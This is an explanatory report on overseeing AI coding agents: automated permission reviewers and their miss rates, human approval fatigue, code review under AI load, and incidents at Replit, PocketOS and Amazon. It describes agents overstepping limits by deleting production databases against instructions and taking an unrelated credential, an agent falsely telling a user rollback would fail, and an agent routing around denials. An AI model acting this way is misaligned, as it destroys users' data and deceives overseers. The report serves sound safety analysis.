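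The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive but wrong justification can't sway the decision. It also removes what the tools returned, because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. The reviewer then checks the action against more than twenty rules, on matters such as destroying data, weakening security or bypassing review, and considers whether the user authorized it. By default, the reviewer trusts only the folder in use and the code repositories already connected to it. A company that wants it to trust other internal systems has to add them.

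When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar arrangement for its coding agent, Codex, in which a separate reviewer agent takes over approval whenever the main agent needs to leave its sandbox. In adversarial tests by an outside firm, Anthropic's reviewer missed 12% of attacks, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

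Judging what the user meant is harder than recognizing danger. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the early version of the reviewer missed about nine (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a developer who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

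Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, independently studied this problem by giving Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 development and operations tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files it may delete. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer allows it.

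| Reviewer | Approved actions outside the permitted scope | Blocked permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |

These figures can't be used to rank the products, because each reviewer judged its own agent's actions. The rates also look far worse than Anthropic's 89%, but much of the difference comes from the tasks. Anthropic planted clearly dangerous commands, whereas Yang and colleagues used ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target. For 132 of their 143 forbidden actions, the rule forbidding the action was in neither the request nor anything else the agent had read.

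Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch. The reviewers now approved between 8% and 26% of the same forbidden actions, and blocked no more than 3% of the permitted ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with these sentences, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. The researchers took the sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so the rules were complete and correct. A company would have to write its own rules, and would sometimes leave something out.

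A stronger model did not solve the problem. Misses stayed about the same for Codex and Qwen Code. For Claude Code they fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in every case that reached its second stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block. Wrong blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

Other errors came from how the reviewers work. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so a reviewer that can't see the agent's earlier lookups can't identify the job's owner. Hiding tool results protects the reviewer from hostile text but also hides the owner's name. In one Codex run, the reviewer rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorized but still approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible.

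Yang and colleagues did not test people on the same actions. The best argument for asking the developer to approve an action is that she wrote the request and knows whose files she meant. Asking her only helps if the approval prompt shows who owns the files and she reads it.

### What people's decisions depend on

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. These respondents described a sensible way of deciding. Nearly all (98%) said they were more likely to grant read-only access, and 81% were more likely to agree when the request had clear limits. About 69% were less likely to let an agent delete files, and 67% were less likely to approve something that didn't fit the task.

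About 62% of them would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it administrator rights. They also paid more attention to unexpected requests and to requests to write, delete or gain greater access.

Despite these principles, only 48% said they read permission requests carefully, while 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing similar requests repeatedly. Others blamed deadlines, or said that clicking every few seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent.

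The volunteers described their own habits, so they may pay less attention than they reported. Based on these accounts, Salerno and colleagues warn product designers that if a tool treats repeated approvals as a preference and stops asking, it may turn a tired user's habit into a permanent permission.

Denying a request can also rule out less than the user thinks. One interviewee denied several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. He could not tell whether the new route was consistent with his refusals. An agent that can't open a password file might legitimately look for a way to finish without the password, or it might try to get the password elsewhere. With a single "deny" button, the user can't specify whether they are refusing one command or forbidding the whole approach.

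Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of these developers, 64% often did so for at least one type. The rate was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or connected services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the finished code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. A company therefore can't assume that developers who review code carefully also check each action closely before approving it.

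Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users probably hear about more problems and see more prompts, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show that awareness causes carelessness, but it gives companies little reason to expect that warnings or more training will make people review actions more closely.

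### Rules that users write in advance

People who tire of deciding case by case could instead set a rule once and let software apply it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

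One group approved every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Group | Excess actions blocked | Excess actions approved when the assistant asked |
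|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 60% | 40% |
| Model passed on some actions | 54% | 46% |
| Wrote rules in advance | 40% | 67% |

After adjustment, the people with rules blocked a share of excess actions 20 percentage points lower than the people who approved every action. They also blocked a smaller share than the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the minutes spent writing the rules.

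The rules failed mainly because people put off deciding until the assistant needed an answer, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. People approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group. For private information, "never" would have blocked every excess action without stopping any necessary one, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. They could not have known this in advance, and a broad ban might have seemed reckless.

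Yan's study doesn't show why people with rules approved more when asked. They may have felt that their rules already protected them, but the study did not test this. Nobody's money or messages were at stake, and some of the excess actions were arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups, so a company shouldn't treat that feeling as evidence that a control works.

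In the group with the model, the model correctly referred all seven excess actions to a person, but people then approved 46% of them. An automated reviewer that only refers risky actions to a person can lose much of its benefit when people approve them anyway. Claude Code's reviewer blocks risky actions itself, which may explain part of its advantage, but this approach also relies more on the model's judgment.

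In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and found few good alternatives on the market to approving each action. The commercial products often made users choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could neither see into nor fully control. The Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even with permissions set to "Needs approval", and users could prevent this only by blocking the tool completely. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, they found no way within the app to withdraw a user's earlier grant of access to a folder.

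The tests took place in May and June 2026, and vendors may have changed the products since. The risk for a company is that an administrator who selects "Needs approval" will believe a person sees every action and tell an auditor so. None of the 21 proposals combined low effort for users, precise rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgment, though several had two of the three.

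### Checking whether an approval works

Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records its later extension to every plan. The company still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. It had earlier said that auto mode could be a step backward for anyone who actually reads every request.

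The advice is reasonable, but the experiment suggests it is harder to follow than it sounds. An engineer who has approved 60 harmless commands that afternoon would find it hard to spot the one that deletes a customer database. If software handled the routine commands, she would have fewer requests to review and more time for each. The prompt could also show which system the command affects, who owns it and whether she can undo the change. Yan's participants saw 18 actions described in plain language and blocked 60% of the excess ones when they approved each action. That is far above the rate in Anthropic's experiment, but the people and tasks differed too much to credit the wording alone.

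A company can also test its approvals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests measuring how long people take to answer, how often they refuse or edit a proposal, and whether they notice deliberately planted wrong proposals. The system must block the planted actions before they take effect. If the approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy allows.

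The method would suit the supervisor who approves refunds above $50. The company could occasionally send her a request with the wrong amount or the wrong customer, and stop the payment if she clicked "allow". Forty such requests over a year would be enough to distinguish a supervisor who catches most errors from one who catches about one in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, but too few to detect a small change in her attention.

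## Who checks the code when agents write most of it?

Other AI programs increasingly check the code that agents write. He, Agarwal and colleagues studied a software company that set out to double its output with AI (*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, 2026). The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%. In most of the remaining human reviews, a colleague approved the change without writing a comment. The company did not undo a larger share of its changes afterward, but that is weak evidence that the code stayed as good.

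Agents now write a lot of code. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that a search of GitHub, where developers store and share code, found 16.46 million public commits (recorded sets of code changes) credited to an AI tool in September 2026. That was 19.8 times the count a year earlier. The search misses uncredited AI-written code, and some of the growth may come from tools that now add the credit automatically.

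### What code review is for

Suppose an agent fixes a checkout page that crashed when the basket was empty. Its new code sends the shopper back to the shop whenever the amount due is zero. The crash is gone and the tests pass, but a colleague who knows the business may notice that paying entirely by gift card also brings the amount due to zero, so those customers can no longer place an order.

Finding defects like this is one purpose of review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) also lists sharing knowledge and ownership of the code. The colleague learns how the checkout works by reading the change, which helps if it breaks while the author is on vacation. She also takes some responsibility for the change when she approves it, and a software team can use her approval to observe segregation of duties.

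An automated reviewer might catch the gift-card fault. But if no person reads the change, nobody on the team learns how the checkout now works, and no second employee can take responsibility for the change.

Agents also make it less clear who the author of a change is. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that, in public GitHub projects, 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were looked at only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable share for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author. A company that requires two people for every change has to decide which role she has. Treating her as the author seems safer, because she chose the task and wants it finished.

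### A company that doubled its output

The company that He and colleagues studied sells customer-support software and has several hundred people in research and development. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed those staff a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

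The researchers compared each developer's output before and after she started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. If her output rose by 40% and theirs by 10%, they would attribute the difference of 30 percentage points to AI. Comparing AI users directly with non-users would have been misleading because early users already produced far more. The method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without AI a developer's output would have changed as her colleagues' did. The trend before developers adopted AI was flat, which supports the assumption. But developers chose when to start, and some may have changed how they worked in the same month.

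By this method, output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached roughly 1.5 times its earlier level with continued use. Average output per active developer rose further, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Much of the additional growth occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, so the researchers can't tell how much of it AI caused. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

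The review figures are simple before-and-after numbers from one company. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Silent approvals stayed at around half of all pull requests, so their number roughly tripled.

The change is easier to see in counts. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company later handled about 310.

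| What people did with the pull request | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it silently | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

These counts are approximate and assume the starting percentages held in early 2025. By this estimate, people commented on more pull requests than before, but far too few to keep up. The number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold.

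Reviewers may read a change carefully and still approve it silently, since a good change may need no comment, and half of pull requests were already approved silently before the target. But the typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month while silently approving twice as many, and the changes were larger, so reviewers probably could not have read them all as closely as before.

The company also recovered some speed by reviewing less. The 90th-percentile completion time for merged pull requests climbed to about 66 hours in 2025, then fell. Fewer changes went through careful review, which remained slow. For pull requests with written human comments, the 90th-percentile time peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

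Code that developers wrote themselves was affected too. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those the company labeled AI-written were no less likely to get a human review than the others. A company that relaxes review because of agents may therefore relax it for all code.

Human review of agent-written code became more common in the public projects that Agarwal and colleagues examined. The share of merged agent-written pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 toward 14% by early 2026, about the same as the share for human-written ones. They note that Yu and colleagues found reviewers approving more and commenting less over time. Public projects may be a poor guide to companies, because volunteers who maintain them can leave an agent's pull request unmerged without missing an employer's target.

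### Why few reversals do not prove that quality held

Developers who regret a change can undo it with another pull request, called a revert. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly at the company He and colleagues studied. They also checked how often developers followed a pull request with a bug fix in the same code repository within a week. Bug fixes were 5.3 percentage points more common after AI-written pull requests, but new features were also 4.8 points more common. The developers seemed to be doing more work in general rather than just repairing more of their own mistakes.

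The researchers reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But someone has to notice a defect before anyone can revert the code, and the gift-card fault shows how long that could take. Customers who can't place an order may leave without complaining. If one does complain, an engineer may ask an agent to patch the code instead of undoing the change, so the fault never appears as a revert. If that engineer isn't the original author, the patch doesn't count as a follow-up fix either.

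The number of problems can also grow while their percentage stays stable. With continued AI use, reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. Bug fixes rose faster, to 2.6 times. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old faults or repairing new ones, but He and colleagues couldn't tell which because they had no access to the company's issue tracker. They also had no records of outages, and some of the problems caused by hard-to-maintain code may not appear for years.

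Other studies have found mixed evidence of these slower problems. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) measured GitHub projects before and after they adopted coding agents. Code complexity rose by 35% in one group of projects and 43% in another, depending on their earlier use of AI. Warnings from software that scans code for likely faults rose by 18% and 19%, though the second increase was not statistically significant. Complex code that works is unlikely to be reverted, but the next developer will find it harder to change safely. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), which also studied open-source projects, found no evidence of broad deterioration after AI adoption. Bug-fix commits rose by 13% at first, but that could have been chance.

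### What reviewers look at now

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which sells coding agents. About 9% of the people they contacted responded, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond.

Among respondents who could compare their work with the time before AI, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted toward larger matters such as design and intent (14% disagreed). AI tools had removed many small errors before a person saw the code, so reviewers could think about the whole. But some of the shift was forced on them. 56% said they now spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem (15% disagreed). 44% said authors discussed designs with them less in advance (20% disagreed), so a reviewer may now learn of a design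 only after an agent has built it.

Some authors could not explain their own pull requests. Among respondents, 24% encountered this at least half the time, and 49% said it had become more common, while 26% said it had become less common. One interviewee described asking authors why they had done something and being told that the AI had done it and they had left it in. This is a serious loss because review depends on being able to question the author. Reviewers also said that oversized changes had become more common (60%, against 13% who said less common), as had reviews that were less thorough than they wanted (47% against 19%).

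Knowledge is also harder to pass on. Respondents felt, by 62% to 19%, that reviews had become less like mentoring. One senior developer complained that his comments now went straight back to a language model. But reviewers noticed that pull request descriptions more often included the needed context and that authors took criticism less personally.

### Why AI review has not relieved the reviewers

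Almost everyone in the survey had some experience with AI code review, and 82% had used it themselves. Most thought it improved the quality (78%) and speed (68%) of their reviews. Yet Newman and colleagues found no link between using it and having less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. Those who used it reported slightly more difficulty than those who didn't.

The most likely explanation is that heavy review loads lead people to adopt the tools. One interviewee built a review agent because he could have spent eight hours a day on reviews alone. The queue can also grow even as each review gets faster, if new pull requests arrive faster than reviewers can clear them. The survey therefore can't show that AI review is useless, and some people who use it might be even further behind without it.

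The tools also create work. More than half of respondents said that, at least half the time, AI comments missed important issues (54%) or were too long or complex (53%), and 28% said checking the comments was difficult or slow that often. A reviewer who gets twelve comments, three of them important, has to read all twelve and still look for what the tool missed. If she skips that search, she saves time but relies completely on the tool to find problems. Nearly half of respondents (46%) worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient after relying on AI.

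### Shortcuts that reviewers take

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised coding agents. The researchers work at Microsoft, as did twelve of the developers. The developers oversaw agents in four ways. They set limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task, planned the work with it, watched it as it worked, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched closely, partly because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so they mostly checked the plan and the finished code.

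When reviewing an agent's code, developers often checked something easier instead. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others skimmed the agent's summary and the names of the functions it had written. They tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer reviewed every line of a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, thought the lines "looked legit," and released it.

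Passing tests don't prove that code is correct, though treating them as proof was the most tempting shortcut. Tests are better evidence than an agent's summary because the code has to run, but they check only the cases somebody thought to include. The agent that fixed the checkout might test it with an empty basket and then with a kettle in the basket. Both tests would pass, but neither would involve a gift card. If the same agent writes the code and the tests, a misunderstanding can end up in both. Some of Newman's interviewees had seen AI-written tests that checked nothing useful.

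One of the 17 developers argued that people could stop reading code if they took full responsibility for the tests and made sure these captured everything the designer wanted. That position is coherent, but someone would still have to think of cases like the gift card in advance. Another developer read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code behaved.

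Seventeen people, mostly from one company, cannot show how common these habits are. Agents have also improved since 2025 and now take on longer tasks. Quick reviews could be safer now because agents make fewer mistakes, or riskier because reviewers can miss more in a longer task.

### What developers say helps

Newman and colleagues asked developers which remedies they had used or seen, apart from AI review itself, and which two had helped most.

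| Remedy | Had used or seen it | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the intent and decisions behind a change | 36% | 26% |
| Teams write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Authors request review only when a change is ready | 41% | 15% |

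Developers rated these remedies from experience, and nobody measured whether they reduced defects. Common practices also have an advantage in the list, because people are unlikely to choose something they have never seen. For example, only 12% knew of training or knowledge-sharing sessions for reviewers, but 10% put them in their top two.

The two most popular remedies return work to the author, which makes sense when code is quick to produce and slow to check. A developer who has to explain the checkout fix may realize that she doesn't know why it tests for a zero total. But an explanation is much less useful if the author has an agent write it and doesn't read it. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors also go through rounds of AI review before asking a colleague to review the code.

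The gift card example mainly shows why teams benefit from writing down what they know. If the team has recorded that gift cards can cover a whole order, both the agent that writes the code and the one that reviews it can use that fact. Rewards for reviewing also matter, because a company that counts merged pull requests, as the one in He's study did, gives developers credit for writing code but not for the hour they spend reading a colleague's.

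### More code than finished software

If people later in the process can't keep up, we would expect much of the extra code never to reach users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a pattern like this among more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using public activity and internal usage data from Microsoft. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same period may have been using AI privately.

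| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI tools, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A release is a packaged version of the software that others can use. The researchers also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used them in the first three months.

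To explain the pattern, they model software production as a chain in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage. If code (C) and human effort (H) have equal weight and both start at 1, the stage's output is (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). Doubling the code without adding human effort would then raise output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

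Review is one of the human stages that could be slowing the growth in releases, but deciding what to build and preparing a launch also take time. Demirer and colleagues infer the bottleneck from the pattern in the data rather than from observing people at work. Teams may also put more changes into each release, so the extra code wasn't necessarily wasted. The data leave out most software that companies build for internal use. Still, a company that buys coding agents without adding capacity for later stages should expect its releases to grow much less than its code.

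### Should a person have to read the code?

Some companies have responded to the bottleneck by removing people from review. Newman and colleagues describe how OpenAI and the software company StrongDM built systems that develop software with little or no human involvement. StrongDM instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." By contrast, Newman and colleagues cite guidelines from OWASP, a software security organization, and Debian, a volunteer-run operating system project. Both require human review of every pull request, for reasons of security and responsibility.

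Agarwal and colleagues collected developers' arguments on both sides from 3,100 blog articles and online discussions, which they sorted with the help of a language model. The collection includes marketing by companies that sell review tools, so it is better evidence of what people argue than of who is right.

One argument against mandatory human review is that each developer can run many agents, while a company can add reviewers only by hiring them or taking them away from other work. Past a certain volume, people will either skim the code or delay every change, whereas automated reviewers respond within minutes. Approval from someone who hasn't read the change adds delay and a false impression of scrutiny, so the company might be better off admitting that nobody checked.

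Supporters of human review reply that automated reviewers often lack the knowledge that matters most. In Newman's survey, 32% of respondents said that at least half the time, AI comments suffered because the tool lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. Supporters also worry that developers who stop reading code will lose their understanding of the system, and with it the ability to judge the next change or repair an outage. Newcomers may never gain that understanding. These losses could build up for a long time without affecting how often changes are reverted, though so far the evidence for them is mostly developers' own accounts.

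The two sides partly disagree about what human review means. Automation looks better when compared with a tired colleague who clicks "approve," and worse when compared with one who reads the change and knows about gift cards. The figures from He and colleagues suggest that companies under pressure get more of the first kind of reviewer. Requiring a person to approve every change won't fix this unless the company also gives people time to read.

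Many developers favor a compromise in which automated checks clear routine changes and people read the risky ones. He and colleagues likewise advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review, and to monitor which code people no longer read. This seems the most sensible approach on present evidence, but sorting changes by risk is difficult. Size is a poor guide, because the checkout fault might take a single line. It would be safer to sort changes by what they can affect, such as payments, logins or customer data, and to have a person read even small changes in those areas.

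A company can also test whether its automated route is safe by having an experienced engineer carefully review a random sample of the changes that no person read and count the serious defects. If the engineer found none in 300 changes, the true rate would probably be below 1%, at least for defects that a careful reader can detect. At a company merging 5,000 such changes a month, that could still mean up to 50 serious defects a month, so a clean result might be good enough for an internal dashboard but not for the payment system.

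## What goes wrong when agents can change live systems?

An agent with the right credential can delete or alter a live system in seconds, before anyone can review the action. Companies in the best-known incidents had rules that should have prevented this, but the rules worked only if the agent followed an instruction or a person stepped in. The damage then depended mainly on whether the company could undo the change, and how quickly.

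Code review gives little protection because many changes to live systems never become pull requests. An engineer or an agent can edit a setting, run a database command or restart a server directly. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) argues that configuration, data and automation set off the worst outages of the past year, rather than pull requests. Agents are also starting many more changes. The post cites Guillermo Rauch of the hosting company Vercel, who said in June 2026 that coding agents triggered more than half of its roughly six million deployments a day, up from under 3% six months earlier. A deployment puts a version of software on a server, and many of Vercel's are previews that customers never see.

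### Replit, July 2025

An early case involved Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs. He was building an app with an agent from Replit, which sells AI coding tools. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), Lemkin said the agent deleted a database even though he had told it not to change any code without permission. The agent also told him that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that this was wrong and that he recovered the data himself.

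Lemkin's only safeguard was an instruction, and the agent still had enough access to violate it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving rollback and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan.

### PocketOS, April 2026

Nine months later, an agent at PocketOS got from a test system to a live one. PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes how the company lost its database on a Friday afternoon. Abdelwahab gives the hosting company Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

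The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and chose to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. To do this, it looked for a token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web addresses. The agent then sent Railway one request to delete a volume that turned out to hold the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

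| What the agent did | Control that existed | Why it did not stop the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chose deletion as the repair | Written rules against destructive commands | The model had to follow them, and no software enforced them |
| Took a token from an unrelated file | PocketOS meant the token only for web addresses | The token gave access to the whole account |
| Reached production during a test job | Separate test and production environments | The token worked in both |
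| Sent the deletion request | Railway's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours | Requests through the API took effect at once |
| Removed the backups from view | Backups of the volume | The same request deleted the volume's backup records |

The written rules offered less protection than they seemed to. When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code. The rule's purpose was obvious, but its wording may not have covered a deletion request to a hosting company, which isn't a git command. The agent also said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test system. A model writes such an explanation afterward, so it isn't reliable evidence of what led to the action.

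An approval prompt might not have helped much either. The command identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers and did not include the word "production". A developer who believed the agent was working on a test system could easily have approved the command.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a token's access could be limited. Crane wrote that every Railway token carried full authority. Abdelwahab replied that Railway already offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but conceded that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice clear. In both accounts, PocketOS had stored a token without knowing what it allowed.

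They also differ on the backups. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that the newest backup he could restore was three months old. By then it was Saturday, and people were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild those records from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, so a copy existed all along, but for more than a day nobody could tell Crane whether he would get the data back.

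The gap between the dashboard and the API existed before the PocketOS deletion. Another customer had lost a volume eleven days earlier, on April 13. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told that customer that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. People mostly used the dashboard and agents mostly used the API, so agents usually worked without that protection.

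Crane concludes that limits belong in the API and the token system, because instructions to a model are only advice. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, agrees and describes such cases as failures of tools rather than agents. He cites other cases in which an agent dropped 87 tables after a warning about a database's structure, or deleted a database server and its backup snapshots. Madden writes for Prisma, which sells database tools, and his argument understates the agent's fault. An agent that searches unrelated files for a credential is behaving badly whatever the token allows. Still, PocketOS could have replaced the token in an afternoon, but it could not make the model reliably cautious.

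### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

Amazon's case is harder to reconstruct because the company disputes the main published account. In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, what they spend, was interrupted for 13 hours. In *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported for the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. According to four people familiar with the matter, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment."

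Three controls should have applied. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorization by default before it takes any action. But a senior AWS employee told Rosner-Uddin that the engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without intervention, which suggests the prompts were off or someone had approved the actions in advance. The engineer's access rights should have prevented such a large change. Amazon says those rights were broader than expected, and employees said the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them. Finally, a second person would normally have had to approve the change, but the engineers involved did not need that approval.

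The next day, Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed the interruption on user error and a role with misconfigured access rights. The company said this could happen with any tool or with manual work, and that the incident affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second AI-related event at AWS entirely false.

Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the access rights. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and some employees already doubted the company's push to use AI tools. The two accounts still agree on most of what a company could act on. The role allowed the deletion, and nobody else had to approve it. They differ over whether to call that an AI failure. A person with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but might have tried a smaller repair first. We can't tell from one incident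 how often an engineer would have made the same choice. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for production access, which guards against mistakes by both people and agents.

### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). In the worst, customers could not check out, see their accounts or view prices for about six hours. AllMind's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, a summary for investors, reports nearly 120,000 lost orders on March 2 and about 6.3 million on March 5, when North American orders fell by 99%. These figures are secondhand.

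The Financial Times and Amazon disagree about how far AI contributed to the outages. The newspaper's article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, quotes a briefing note and an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. Amazon responded in a public statement.

| Question | Financial Times, from internal documents | Amazon's public statement |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI contribute? | A "trend of incidents" in recent months had several factors, including "Gen-AI assisted changes" | Only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code |
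| What went wrong? | Staff used generative AI in new ways before safeguards were fully in place | In the one AI-related case, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated wiki |
| Is there a new approval rule? | Junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes | Amazon introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools |

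The accounts of AI's role may conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different periods. The briefing note described several months, while Amazon's statement covers outages within about a week. Roytburg reports that the newspaper also saw two versions of an internal document, and that someone had removed the reference to AI before the meeting. The removal could mean that Amazon wanted to hide the connection, or that a first draft had overstated it. Amazon says the newspaper later corrected some of its initial claims.

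Accounts of the approval rule conflict more directly. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes, but other reports describe stricter approval of some kind. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes temporary measures on about 335 of the most critical retail systems, and AllMind says they include two-person review and formal documentation. If these measures apply to every change, with or without AI, Amazon could truthfully deny a special rule for AI users while still making approval stricter for them. But that would not explain the sentence about senior engineers in Treadwell's note.

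AI may also not be the main cause. Amazon had cut thousands of jobs, and engineers told the Financial Times that their units faced more urgent incidents each day as a result. Amazon disputes this. Internal documents quoted in *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* trace some failures to two-person authorization that was missing or that staff had bypassed.

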